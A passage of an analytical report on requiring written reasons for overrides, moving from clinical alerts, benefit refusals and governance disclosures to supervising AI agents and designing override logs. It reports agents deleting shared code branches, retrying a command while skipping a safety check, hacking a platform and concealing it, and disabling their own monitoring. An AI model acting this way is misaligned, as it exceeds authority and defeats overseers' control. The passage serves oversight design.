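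Prescribers chose "other" 98 times and were supposed to explain why in writing, but they left the explanation blank 80 times. When Slight and colleagues read the notes, they found a possible reason for 70 of those 80 overrides, so a blank box doesn't mean that the doctor had no reason. An entry of "will monitor" also doesn't show that the doctor did so. Overall, these prescribers made mostly sound decisions but recorded their reasons poorly.

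Stock reasons also dominate in recent data. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) covers 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98.9%. For 43% of the overrides, they chose "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which doesn't sound like a reason about allergies. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. For 88% of overrides, doctors promised to measure the pressure again, review the chart, or talk to the patient.

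Free text doesn't reliably prevent boilerplate. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined over four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 38% of them, and for another 43% they picked "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. They typed their own text in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

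### Reasons written to survive a court

Doctors who override an alert rarely expect anyone to challenge their wording. Officials who refuse benefits or housing do expect it, and they often have lawyers to help them, so their reasons should be better.

In *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), an American appeals court reviewed a decision to deny disability benefits to Christine Bjornson, who had severe headaches and had undergone about nine operations on her brain and spine. The judge who denied her claim worked for the Social Security Administration, and his decision included a paragraph that the agency had drafted for its judges to insert. According to this template, her account of her symptoms was "not credible to the extent" that it conflicted with the assessment of her ability to work.

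Judge Richard Posner, writing for the appeals court, pointed out that this was backwards. Her ability to work depended largely on whether she was telling the truth about her headaches, so that had to be decided first. The government defended the template as an indispensable aid to overworked judges, but its lawyer admitted, when the court asked, that he didn't know what the template meant.

Posner also found mistakes in the reasons the benefits judge had written himself. The judge suggested that one doctor had exaggerated out of sympathy for his patient, but the doctor was a stranger whom the state had hired to examine Bjornson. The judge also took a note that she had to sit or lie down several times a day as a sign that she could do a desk job, although a desk job doesn't allow lying down. The court could find these errors because the judge had been specific. The template contained no facts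 about Bjornson that he could have got wrong, which makes such wording attractive to anyone who fears correction.

Two years later, the same court was still complaining about the template when it overturned another refusal (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2014). But the Illinois State Bar Association's *Loveless v. Colvin* summarises a case in which a refusal containing the template stood because the judge had also justified it from the evidence. That seems right, since a decision can be sound even if it includes a useless paragraph. However, upholding such refusals also leaves the agency with little reason to delete the paragraph.

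English councils must give homeless people written reasons for refusing to house them. The legal scholar Simon Halliday studied three councils that faced frequent court challenges, in fieldwork that also produced *Institutional Racism in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*. He found that years of litigation had taught officers how to make a decision look lawful on paper without changing how they decided. They wrote letters that would survive judicial review, in which a court decides whether an official acted lawfully, but they went on making unlawful decisions.

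Cowan and Marsh (2026) report in *The housing crisis goes to law* that the letters still follow a template. They studied reported court cases, so they mostly saw contested letters, and they point out that most letters never face a legal challenge. The letters often cite the shortage of housing. In one case, a council had placed a family four hours by bus from the children's school. In its letter, the council accepted that the children would benefit from living nearer, then cited the severe shortage of accommodation.

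The shortage was real, and the law lets councils take it into account. But the same sentence would have been true in a letter to any other family in the area, so it doesn't explain why this family had to move so far. A reviewer who looks only for false statements will miss this kind of boilerplate. Cowan and Marsh also warn that a letter may be a rationalisation, and that readers can't know whether it gives the council's real reasons.

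### Companies that must comply or explain

British listed companies can depart from the detailed provisions of the corporate governance code, such as the recommendation that different people serve as chair and chief executive. For decades, British company law has required them to explain each departure in their annual report, but not to give reasons for complying.

For *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005), Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud read the explanations that 245 large companies gave between 1998 and 2004. They counted an explanation as specific if it contained checkable facts about the company's circumstances. The engineering group BBA, for instance, explained that it had not yet chosen a senior independent director because it had appointed three new non-executives in the past year and wanted to let the board settle. Reuters, by contrast, considered such an appointment "unnecessary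 at present".

Companies gave no explanation for 17% of their departures. For most provisions, about two in ten departures had no explanation, six had a general one and two had a specific one. This breakdown is generous to the companies, because Arcot and colleagues didn't assess whether the specific explanations made business sense.

A company's explanations hardly improved with practice. It typically repeated the same poor explanation each year until it complied. Arcot and colleagues blame the investors, who are supposed to judge the explanations but pressed for compliance instead. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions in the study with little or no explanation, and shareholders apparently didn't mind while profits were good. After a series of profit warnings in 2004 and 2005, they wanted independent directors rather than better explanations.

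Other evidence from the same system is more positive. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which is responsible for the code, found perfunctory explanations in only a minority of the roughly 60 annual reports it examined. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) also cites a survey by the accountants Grant Thornton, in which two-thirds of the companies that departed from the code gave meaningfully detailed explanations. Explanations may have improved, and Arcot and colleagues had already found more specific ones after 2001. The survey also used an easier test, because a company can write a detailed explanation without including any checkable facts.

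Fewer companies now give any explanation. According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), the number of companies disclosing a departure in its yearly samples fell from 73 in 2022 to 25 in 2025, when the sample was 100. Part of this decline is a real change in behaviour. According to ISS's *The FRC's Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024), the drop in 2024 came mainly from companies bringing directors' pensions into line with those of other staff.

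But in *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), the regulator, the FRC, complains that companies have come to feel they can't depart from the code, and that striving for strict compliance often produces boilerplate. It also found several companies that claimed full compliance when they had departed from a provision. Companies that do explain a departure can still be vague. One justified keeping a chair who wasn't independent by saying the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

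### Why people write it

High volume probably explains only some of the poor reasons. Patients in the 2026 allergy study triggered an average of 11 alerts each, too many for anyone to write a thoughtful explanation for every one. But a large company writes one governance report a year, with lawyers to help, and most of the explanations that Arcot and colleagues read were still poor. Giving overseers fewer cases would probably reduce gibberish such as "Gjgfh" more than stock phrases such as "in the best interests of the company".

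Hospitals often have no one reading the written reasons, whereas companies had readers who didn't care. Researchers at Partners HealthCare in Boston discovered some faulty alerts only because a student happened to be going through the comments doctors had typed when overriding them, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*. Doctors had been reporting the faults in those comments, but no one responsible for the alerts had noticed.

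People also reuse whatever worked last time. Once the system or a court has accepted a phrase, writing a new one takes more effort and carries more risk, so a council ends up citing the housing shortage in letter after letter. A list of reason codes speeds this up because it gives people safe phrases from the start. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports the same few reasons across hospitals, such as "will monitor" and "patient tolerated before".

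Fear of litigation makes people write more carefully to some extent, but not necessarily more informatively. Halliday's officers took a lot of care over their letters, but they did so to make them hard for a judge to fault. An overseer whose notes may end up in a lawsuit has the same incentive to leave out the doubtful details, which are the ones a colleague would most want to know.

### Can the rule work if the text is useless?

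Defenders of reasons rules can reply that poor text doesn't matter much, because the prompt can change a decision before anyone writes a reason. In the antibiotic trial, clinicians who cancelled their orders didn't have to explain anything, so the written reasons leave out everyone the prompt dissuaded and can't be used to count them.

Some evidence supports this reply. In the Chicago pilots, clinicians explained only 21% of the tests that set off an alert, yet similar alerts reduced testing in the later randomised trial. The request for a reason was only one part of those alerts, however. Among the British companies, the share that followed all eight provisions rose from under 10% to 56% during years when most explanations were poor. But investors were also pressing for compliance, and some companies may have adopted the provisions because they thought them sensible.

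Stock phrases could still weaken the effect of requiring reasons if that effect depends on the effort of writing them. In the earlier model of blame, the effort of writing a note raised the overseer's threshold for overriding from 50% to 60%. Once she knows that "not consistent with policy" is always accepted, the effort might fall by 90%, and the threshold to 51%. Stock phrases should matter less if the prompt works by reminding her of a guideline, or of colleagues who may read her note.

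For the payment agent, a weaker deterrent to overriding would be welcome, because even a 50% threshold for overrides is far too high for the company. But the company would lose the checking, since the reviewer can write "not consistent with policy" without looking at anything.

The value of the record is a separate matter from the effect on the decision. A reason helps a reviewer if it turns up more often with good overrides than with bad ones, or the reverse. In symbols, for a reason r,

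odds that the override was correct, given r = odds before reading r × P(r | correct) / P(r | needless).

If the last fraction is 1, the reviewer learns nothing from the reason, which is a fairly exact definition of boilerplate. In an invented example, the overseer of the payment agent has made 55 overrides under the one-sided rule, 45 of them correct, and gave these reasons.

| Reason | Correct | Needless | Share correct |
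|---|---|---|---|
| Bank details differ from contract | 27 | 1 | 96% |
| Not consistent with policy | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| New supplier | 0 | 5 | 0% |

Overall, 82% of her overrides were correct, so "not consistent with policy" adds no information. The other two reasons do, and "new supplier" does so because it is a bad reason. A manager who saw this table would talk to her about new suppliers. But to fill in the table, the company would have to find out which of the stopped payments were genuine.

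Even crude comments can be useful if someone reads them all. A doctor who types that an alert is stupid hasn't justified her override very well, but her comment may help the hospital discover that the alert is broken. After the student's discovery, the Partners researchers searched systematically through override comments, partly by looking for irritable words. Their 2019 paper, *Cranky comments*, reports that the comments revealed malfunctions in 26% of the alert rules then active.

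Good explanations can also contain information that readers neglect. Arcot and colleagues calculated that shares in companies that complied or gave specific explanations earned about 5% a year more than those in companies with general explanations or none. The gap exceeded 12% after some adjustments for risk. They didn't adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so the true gap may be smaller. Better-run companies probably write better explanations, in which case an investor who read them could have learned something about the management.

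### When an AI drafts the reason

After an overseer clicks "reject", a language model can now read the invoice and the contract and write a fluent reason for her to accept. The antibiotic trial doesn't show whether accepting a ready-made reason would work as well as writing one, because Persell and colleagues didn't offer clinicians any.

Drafting the note for the overseer would remove most of the effort, and with it whatever part of the deterrent depends on effort. It might even encourage overrides. In the model, if a polished note also cuts the blame for a needless override from 1 to 0.4, and accepting the draft takes no effort, her threshold for overriding falls to 0.4/1.4, or 29%. That is closer to what the company wants, but it happens because the note better protects her from blame, and she could reject a payment without having looked at it.

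The damage to the record could be worse. Arcot and colleagues could treat checkable facts as a sign of a good explanation because a company that hadn't thought about its circumstances was unlikely to supply any. But a language model can supply an invoice number, an amount and a supplier's history for every override, including the careless ones. If all 55 notes in the example read like "bank details differ from contract", 82% of them will belong to correct overrides, but the notes won't help the reviewer tell which ones. She can still check whether the facts are true, but she can no longer assume that the overseer checked them.

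People have let others write their reasons before, with discouraging results. The Social Security template was a prewritten reason that the government's own lawyer couldn't explain. In Liu's study, judges who left the writing to someone else became more biased, although the later experiment with AI drafts gave mixed evidence. Unlike the template, an AI draft would at least be about the specific case.

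However, the reasons people write unaided are easy to improve on. Software that searched the chart might have found the explanation for many of the 70 overrides that Slight and colleagues traced in the notes, and a factual summary would be more useful to the next doctor than "CCCC". But the reason the software finds may not be the doctor's. Some of the airline pilots in the automation experiments remembered warning signs that had never been there, and an overseer who approves a plausible draft could easily come to remember it as her own reasoning.

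## What is different when the thing overridden is an AI agent?

In nearly all the studies so far, a person received one recommendation at a time, such as whether to release a defendant on bail, and accepted or changed it. An AI agent takes a long series of actions, often quickly, and may ask its overseer for approval hundreds of times. Some of its actions can be irreversible. It can also read the overseer's reason for rejecting an action and change what it does next, which a risk score or sales forecast can't do.

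### Small risks add up over a long run

Suppose the payment agent takes 100 steps to work through a batch of invoices, and each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one step is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In the earlier invented example, the overseer caught 75% of wrong proposals without a one-sided reasons rule and 56% with it. If she reviewed every step of this run, the rule would raise the chance of at least one missed error from about 22% to 35%.

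The rule would also prevent about three needless overrides per run. This matters more here than in the earlier example, where 8% of proposals were wrong, because an agent that is right more often gives the overseer more chances to reject a correct proposal. The rule now does more harm than good only if a missed error is more than about 17 times as harmful as a needless override, compared with twice as harmful in the earlier example. So a one-sided rule becomes easier to defend as agents make fewer mistakes, provided the remaining mistakes aren't much worse.

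Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's log of misbehaviour by its coding agents. A user asked one agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old working versions of a project's code. The agent went to delete versions on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another agent tried to restructure a live database. Needlessly blocking an action like that might delay the work by a few minutes, while failing to block a harmful one could set it back by weeks.

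Real steps aren't independent either. If the payment agent reads the wrong contract at step 3, its next 40 payments may be wrong in the same way, and each will look normal beside the others. An overseer who stops the agent at step 4 prevents all of those errors with one override.

### How people supervise agents now

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. As with the Polish job centres, that figure doesn't show how often people approved actions they disagreed with, or whether they read the prompts.

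As users gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to move from checking each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic notes that part of the rise may come from users changing the default settings to suit their preferences. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between user messages), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

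The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase in interruptions, which is small, at four more per 100 turns. People who no longer approve each action have given up many chances to catch an error, and the figures don't show whether the extra interruptions make up for that.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent may have needed less correction, or the staff may have watched it less closely.

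An AI agent also stops on its own to ask questions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. An overseer who answers "which bank account should I use?" corrects the agent without overriding it, so a rule that requires reasons only for overrides adds nothing to her work. If the agent had guessed an account and asked her to approve the payment, she would have had to write a reason to correct it. But questions help only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

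All these figures come from one company's coding tool, whose users mostly oversee tasks they set themselves. They want the code to work, and no manager reads their reasons for rejecting a command. An employee who oversees a payment agent has less to lose when a payment goes wrong and more reason to worry about what her manager thinks.

### Approval fatigue and the one-click approval

Anthropic, like Mitchell and colleagues, warns of approval fatigue. According to a separate Anthropic analysis, Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which gives them ample time to develop this fatigue.

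A rule that requires reasons only for rejections adds work at the few prompts where the overseer was paying enough attention to object. Suppose she sees 200 prompts a day and accepts 93% of them. At two seconds a click, her 186 approvals take about six minutes. If each of the 14 rejections requires a 30-second note, the notes take seven minutes, more than half her reviewing time. She could save nearly all of those seven minutes by approving everything.

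She may also have trouble explaining a rejection because she doesn't understand the action. Lumbroso (2026) points out in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that several coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time they have. Not understanding a command is a good reason to reject it, but an embarrassing one to write down. An organisation with a one-sided rule should therefore accept "I can't tell what this does" as a reason, or its overseers may approve the actions they understand least.

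A reviewer could also avoid giving reasons by no longer reviewing what the agent does. Doctors in the antibiotic trial could avoid the prompt by recording a different diagnosis, but they had to do it one patient at a time. Someone using an agent can avoid thousands of prompts by changing one setting, and Anthropic says many Claude Code users have set up blanket permissions for convenience. If a company required a reason for every rejection but left such settings available, its override rate could fall almost to zero because nobody was checking the agent's actions.

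Anthropic's remedy for fatigue is a mode in which a second AI model decides which actions to block. In the company's tests, this model needlessly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. The 17% figure is imprecise because the sample is small, but it is high enough to explain why Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with this mode on high-stakes systems.

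Requiring a reason for either approving or rejecting every prompt would remove the incentive to approve just to avoid writing one. But at 200 prompts a day and 30 seconds per note, a reviewer would spend 100 minutes a day writing, and most notes would soon be boilerplate. Cutting the number of prompts first makes more sense. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it is. A company could let a payment agent read invoices and prepare transfers freely, ask for approval only before it sends money, and require a short reason for either decision.

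### Stopping an agent in an emergency

An agent that asks for approval waits for the answer, but one that is already running keeps working while an overseer decides whether to stop it. If the payment agent sends a transfer every two seconds and she has to write a 30-second reason before the stop takes effect, 15 more transfers go out. The median coding agent turn in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* lasted about 45 seconds, so many turns would end before a user had noticed a problem and explained it.

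In autumn 2026 Microsoft made two public arguments for agents that people can always stop. In September it published a draft code of conduct for its own AI. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require the company's AI never to resist correction or shutdown, and would treat any breach as a failure, to discourage the AI from going to dangerous lengths to finish a task. The code is supposed to guide the development of future models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

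The other argument came in October from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) compares AI models to powerful employees, who may make mistakes or be working for someone else without their employer knowing. He argues that companies should therefore assume from the start that a model is compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to pause it or shut it down in the middle of a task.

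Nadella doesn't discuss whether that person should have to give a reason, but requiring one would weaken the brake. A model's willingness to shut down at once does little good if the software around it requires a written explanation first. An overseer is also likely to need to stop an agent before she knows what has gone wrong. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and sometimes tried to hide what they had done, BNN Bloomberg reports. Someone watching such agents may notice that something is odd long before she can say what it is.

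Needless stops can also do harm, though. A long run may contain hours of unfinished work, and an agent stopped halfway through moving customer records could leave some duplicated and others missing. If every blocked action ended the run, a checker that wrongly blocked just 0.4% of ordinary actions would end 55% of runs in which it checked 200 such actions. Anthropic avoids this by letting the agent look for a safer way to continue after a block. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A nervous overseer with a stop button could do similar harm, and if she never had to explain her stops, her employer might not find out why she kept making them.

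A reasonable compromise is to let the overseer pause the agent immediately and explain afterwards, before anyone restarts the agent or cancels the run for good. Pausing is usually less disruptive than shutting down because the agent can often pick up where it left off. The overseer's explanation might be one-sided or misremembered, but a reviewer could check it against a record of the agent's actions. Nadella wants every meaningful action by a model to leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read.

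Even if the overseer could stop the agent first and explain afterwards, knowing that she would have to fill in a form could still deter her. The organisation would have to convince her that it won't punish a needless stop made in good faith. The rule would also still examine only decisions to stop the agent, unless someone reviewed a sample of the runs that nobody stopped.

### When the agent reads the reason

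Few people read the reasons doctors typed when they prescribed an antibiotic, but an agent can read an overseer's reason within seconds and use it to correct the rest of its run.

Lumbroso describes having AI agents build a phone app without reading their code. When the text on one screen was too small, he said so and explained that users had to be able to read that screen at a glance. The explanation gave the agents a principle for later choices, whereas "make the text bigger" would have fixed only that screen. He argues more generally that an agent given an order without a reason can't tell which departures from it would serve the order's purpose. As Lumbroso acknowledges, this was one person's account of his own project, and he never tried giving orders without reasons for comparison.

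A reason should matter most when the agent would otherwise look for another way to do what the overseer has refused. In Anthropic's log, one agent whose command failed a safety check tried again with an instruction to skip the check. If an overseer rejects a payment without giving a reason, the agent might resubmit it as two smaller ones. An overseer who writes "The bank details changed last week, so don't pay until the supplier confirms them by phone" rules that out and tells the agent what would make the payment acceptable.

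This gives the overseer a reason to write well that the doctors and council officers didn't have. If she types "not consistent with policy", the agent has to guess what she meant, and she may have to reject its next attempt too. A good note may save her more time than it takes to write, and if so, the requirement would hardly discourage her from overriding.

The agent may also apply the reason too broadly. Schauer observed that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports, and an agent can act on the general version immediately. After the note about changed bank details, it might hold up every supplier that has changed its phone number. Agents can also interpret permissions too broadly. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed two cases in October in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken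 monitoring of their own behaviour. In one case, the agent stretched an earlier, much narrower instruction.

An AI agent can also misread an approval. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its checking model had let through. In most of them, the model had recognised the danger but mistaken something in the session for consent, such as a vague request or the user's earlier approval of a similar action. An agent could make the same mistake when an overseer approves an action without comment, because it can't tell how far the approval extends. The overseer could set a limit by writing "Approved for this invoice only", but a rule that requires reasons only for overrides wouldn't require her to do so.

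The agent can also generate arguments for its proposals. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its checking model because a persuasive explanation might lead that model to a bad decision. Human overseers usually see these explanations, and a tired overseer could easily paste one into the reasons box. The forecasting tournament showed that a persuasive explanation can accompany an inaccurate judgment.

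Some of these problems are easier to study in agents than in people. Lumbroso proposes testing an agent's recorded reasons by running the same model again with one fact changed and checking whether its choice changes as those reasons imply. A company could adapt this to its overseers' notes by giving a copy of the payment agent the note about bank details, along with some invoices it should hold and some it should pay, and counting how many it handles correctly.

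### Which earlier findings carry over

The judgments in this table are inferences from studies of other tasks.

| Earlier finding | Does it carry over to agents? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People depart from a recommendation less often when departing takes more effort | Probably, and the effect may be larger | The overseer faces many more prompts and can often switch them off |
| Fewer departures improved care in the antibiotic trial | Only where the agent is nearly always right and its mistakes are cheap to fix | One missed error may be impossible to undo |
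| People miss errors when an automated aid gives no warning | Probably | Long runs contain many steps that nobody checks |
| Judges seemed less biased when they wrote reasons before deciding | Perhaps for single high-stakes approvals, but not for emergency stops | The agent keeps working while the overseer writes |
| People drift towards what they think their audience wants | Probably, where a manager reads the reasons | The agent has no power over the overseer's job |
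| Written reasons turn into boilerplate | Less often where the agent acts on the reason | A vague note leads to another bad proposal |
| Bail judges' overrides were mostly bad | Uncertain | Overseers can check an account number but not a prediction about a defendant |
| Staff made good overrides when they had information the tool lacked | Yes, but the advantage may shrink | Companies may give agents access to the same records |
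| Nobody sees what would have happened without the override | Mostly | Rerunning the agent shows what it would have done, but not whether the invoice was genuine |
| Mock jurors blamed people more for wrongly overriding a correct machine | Uncertain | The radiologist ignored a warning, while an overseer who stops an agent is usually being cautious |

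## How should an override log be built and tested?

An override log stores each override with its reason and its later outcome. The law provides little guidance on building one, because it covers overseers' power to intervene in much more detail than what they should write down.

### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI for recruiting staff or for identifying people remotely by their faces. They probably don't cover an agent that pays suppliers or tidies a customer database, which means many companies can treat the duties as a guide.

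The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a high-risk system to let overseers disregard, override or reverse its output and interrupt its operation with a stop button or something similar. It doesn't require them to explain why. Requiring overseers to complete a form before the stop button works would be hard to reconcile with this article.

The Act also requires records, but mostly of what the machine did. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to automatically log events that help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working. The log must identify the people who checked a result only when the system is used for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm each match. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight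 to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. A log could satisfy both articles without recording reasons for overrides.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start dates at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

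The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closer to recommending a reasons rule. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) offers practical advice rather than legal interpretation. It says operators "might also need" to give feedback or an explanation when they reject an output, which would be a one-sided reasons rule. It also says operators have real influence over a system only if they don't fear consequences for overriding it. The two pieces of advice conflict if the explanation goes to the person whose reaction the operator fears.

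The guide to keeping logs from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, isn't binding either. One example in the *Records guide* (2025) is a system that assesses employees for promotion. The suggested record includes the decisions people make after the assessment and their justification for them. This covers decisions that follow the assessment as well as those that depart from it, so it amounts to a two-sided rule, though the guide doesn't present it as one.

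Banking has the most developed rules. Banks use statistical models to rate how likely borrowers are to default, and staff can override the ratings. Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks to document when staff may do so, record each override and who was responsible, and analyse how loans with overridden ratings performed. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), which banks must "make every effort" to comply with, also call for the rationale for each override. The Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* adds that banks should compare the model's performance before and after overrides, and improve the model if staff override it often.

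| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | Reason for an override? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Power to override and stop the system | No |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs of events | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent overseers; logs kept for at least six months | No |
| EDPS paper | Conditions for effective oversight | Perhaps |
| AESIA guide | Suggested contents of a log | In one example, for every decision |
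| Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 172(3) | Record of each override and analysis of later performance | Not in the article itself |
| EBA guidelines | Monitoring of overrides and their effect on the model | Yes |

The bank rules are the best model for an override log because they call for checking whether overrides were good decisions. This is easier for banks because they eventually learn whether a borrower repaid. Companies that use agents will often have to investigate how an override turned out.

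### One entry, field by field

Suppose a retailer's agent is tidying the customer database. It asks to delete 412 records of customers who have bought nothing for three years. The overseer opens a few of the records, sees that one customer is still waiting for a refund, and rejects the request. The log entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and times | 0731; request 10:02, decision 10:04, reason 10:05 |
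| Agent and version | Records agent, version 3.2 |
| Task | Remove inactive customers |
| Proposed action | Permanently delete 412 customer records |
| Agent's stated grounds | No purchases in three years |
| What the overseer saw | Summary screen; records 20377, 20418 and 20502 |
| Overseer and decision | Overseer 14; rejected |
| Reason code | Conflicts with another record |
| Case-specific fact | Customer 20418 has had a refund claim open since 3 November |
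| Instruction to the agent | Leave out customers with open claims and ask again |
| Reader | Records auditor, within one week |
| What happened next | Agent asked to delete 375 records; overseer approved |
| Later verdict | Correct: 37 of the 412 customers had open claims |

The overseer fills in only the decision, the code, the fact and, if she wants the agent to try again, the instruction. Software can supply nearly everything else. Most of these automatic fields also appear in AESIA's list of common log contents, which includes an identifier, the time, and the model's version, inputs and outputs.

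The last two rows let the company learn from the decisions it logs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls for a "decision–action lineage", a chain of records that runs from the original data through the decision and the action to its effect. If the retailer's log stopped at "rejected", nobody could tell from it whether the agent had corrected its mistake or asked to delete the same customers in smaller batches.

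Someone other than the overseer should enter the verdict, and the form must include "unknown" as an option. Here the auditor can count the open claims, but when a payment is rejected, she may never learn whether the invoice was genuine. If the form accepts only "correct" or "needless", she will have to guess.

The entry has a row for what the overseer saw because memory is unreliable, as the airline pilots' reports showed. The row also shows whether an overseer who approved a deletion had opened any of the records. But storing every click also means watching staff closely, and Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, use audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability while creating privacy risks. Here, the log could preserve the personal details that the agent was supposed to delete. The entry therefore gives record numbers instead of names,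 and the company should restrict who can look up those numbers.

The log also needs entries for edits, because otherwise an overseer could use an edit to avoid explaining a rejection. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act, includes users' changes among the things to log.

### What the overseer should write, and when

Reason codes alone proved unreliable in the Harvard prescribing study, and free text alone was often gibberish at the Saudi hospitals. Adding one short, case-specific fact to the code gives the reader something to look up. The fact is specific enough if it would be false when pasted into most other entries. For example, "Customer 20418 has had a refund claim open since 3 November" passes this test, while "deletion could cause problems" does not.

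Some good overrides will fail that check because the overseer can't yet point to a fact. The list of codes should include "I can't tell what this does" and "looks wrong, can't say why". When she picks one of these, she could use the second box to say what she would need to see before approving. The company can also track how often "looks wrong" overrides turn out to be correct. If half of them do, it should keep allowing them, at least where a missed error does far more harm than a needless delay.

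An overseer should be able to stop a running agent first and explain afterwards. When the agent is waiting for approval, the system can ask for the fact behind her decision before she confirms it. Writing first seemed to help Liu's judges, but Tetlock's findings suggest that it is more likely to help when the overseer can't easily guess what her reader wants.

How to build and test an override log depends on who will read it. Each entry should name its reader, partly because unread comments are wasted, as many were at Partners HealthCare. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, similarly argues that an organisational chart isn't enough to prove that oversight exists. The company needs to show who reviews, what they can decide and what should make them step in.

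A manager whose bonus depends on speed would be a poor choice to read the log. The EDPS describes field experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out. Overseers will probably pick up their employer's wishes in the same way, whatever the form says. Choosing a reader from another team should help a little. Changing the reader every few months might also help, much like a proposal the EDPS discusses to rotate auditors to keep them impartial, but each new reader will need time to learn which facts matter.

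Managers should not reward or punish overseers for the number of overrides they make. According to the EDPS, local managers at some of the Polish job centres discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. If a company instead decided that 95% agreement looked too high and set a quota of rejecting one request in ten, staff would have to find objections even on days when the agent had made no mistakes. A better response to frequent overrides is to look for the fault in the model, as the bank guidelines advise.

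Judging overseers by whether their overrides were correct would be fairer, but the study of bail judges suggests that this takes more data than most companies will have. Until they have much more data, companies can use the log to identify which types of request cause trouble more reliably than which overseers are good.

### How much writing is worth it?

Suppose an overseer handles 200 requests a day, rejects or edits ten of them, and needs one minute to find and write each reason.

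| Reasons required for | Reasons a day | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 10 | 10 |
| Every decision | 200 | 200 |
| Overrides and a random 10% of approvals | 29 | 29 |

Requiring a reason for every decision would take more than three hours a day. Sampling takes only 19 minutes more than the one-sided rule and provides some evidence about the approvals, where the missed errors are.

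Approving is still easier than overriding, however. An override takes sixty seconds of writing, compared with an average of six for an approval. The company could remove the difference by sampling both at the same rate. In the same 29 minutes, it could collect reasons for 14.5% of all decisions, but then between eight and nine of the ten daily overrides would go unexplained, and the agent would often get no feedback on why the overseer rejected its proposal. A quicker override form is probably the better way to narrow the gap.

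The company also has to decide when to tell the overseer that a request has been picked for the sample. If she knows before she decides, she will probably look harder at that request than at the others, and the sampled approvals will make her work seem better than it is. Telling her after she clicks avoids this, but she will then be defending a choice she has already made. The company should tell her afterwards if it wants to know how well she normally works, but beforehand for the most dangerous requests, where better decisions matter more than a fair sample.

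This suggests dividing the requests by risk. The overseer would have to give a reason for approving or rejecting any permanent deletion or large payment before the agent could act. The system would sample the rest at random. The EDPS also recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and warns that reviewing a sample afterwards may find a harmful decision only after the harm is done.

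Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment suggests that the sample is unlikely to make overseers more careful about everything else. The main reason to sample approvals is to learn which mistakes overseers are approving. Someone has to check the sampled approvals, which takes longer than writing them up. At five minutes each, checking all 19 would take 95 minutes a day. Checking five a day would take 25 minutes and cover 100 approvals in 20 working days.

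### Estimating the errors nobody stopped

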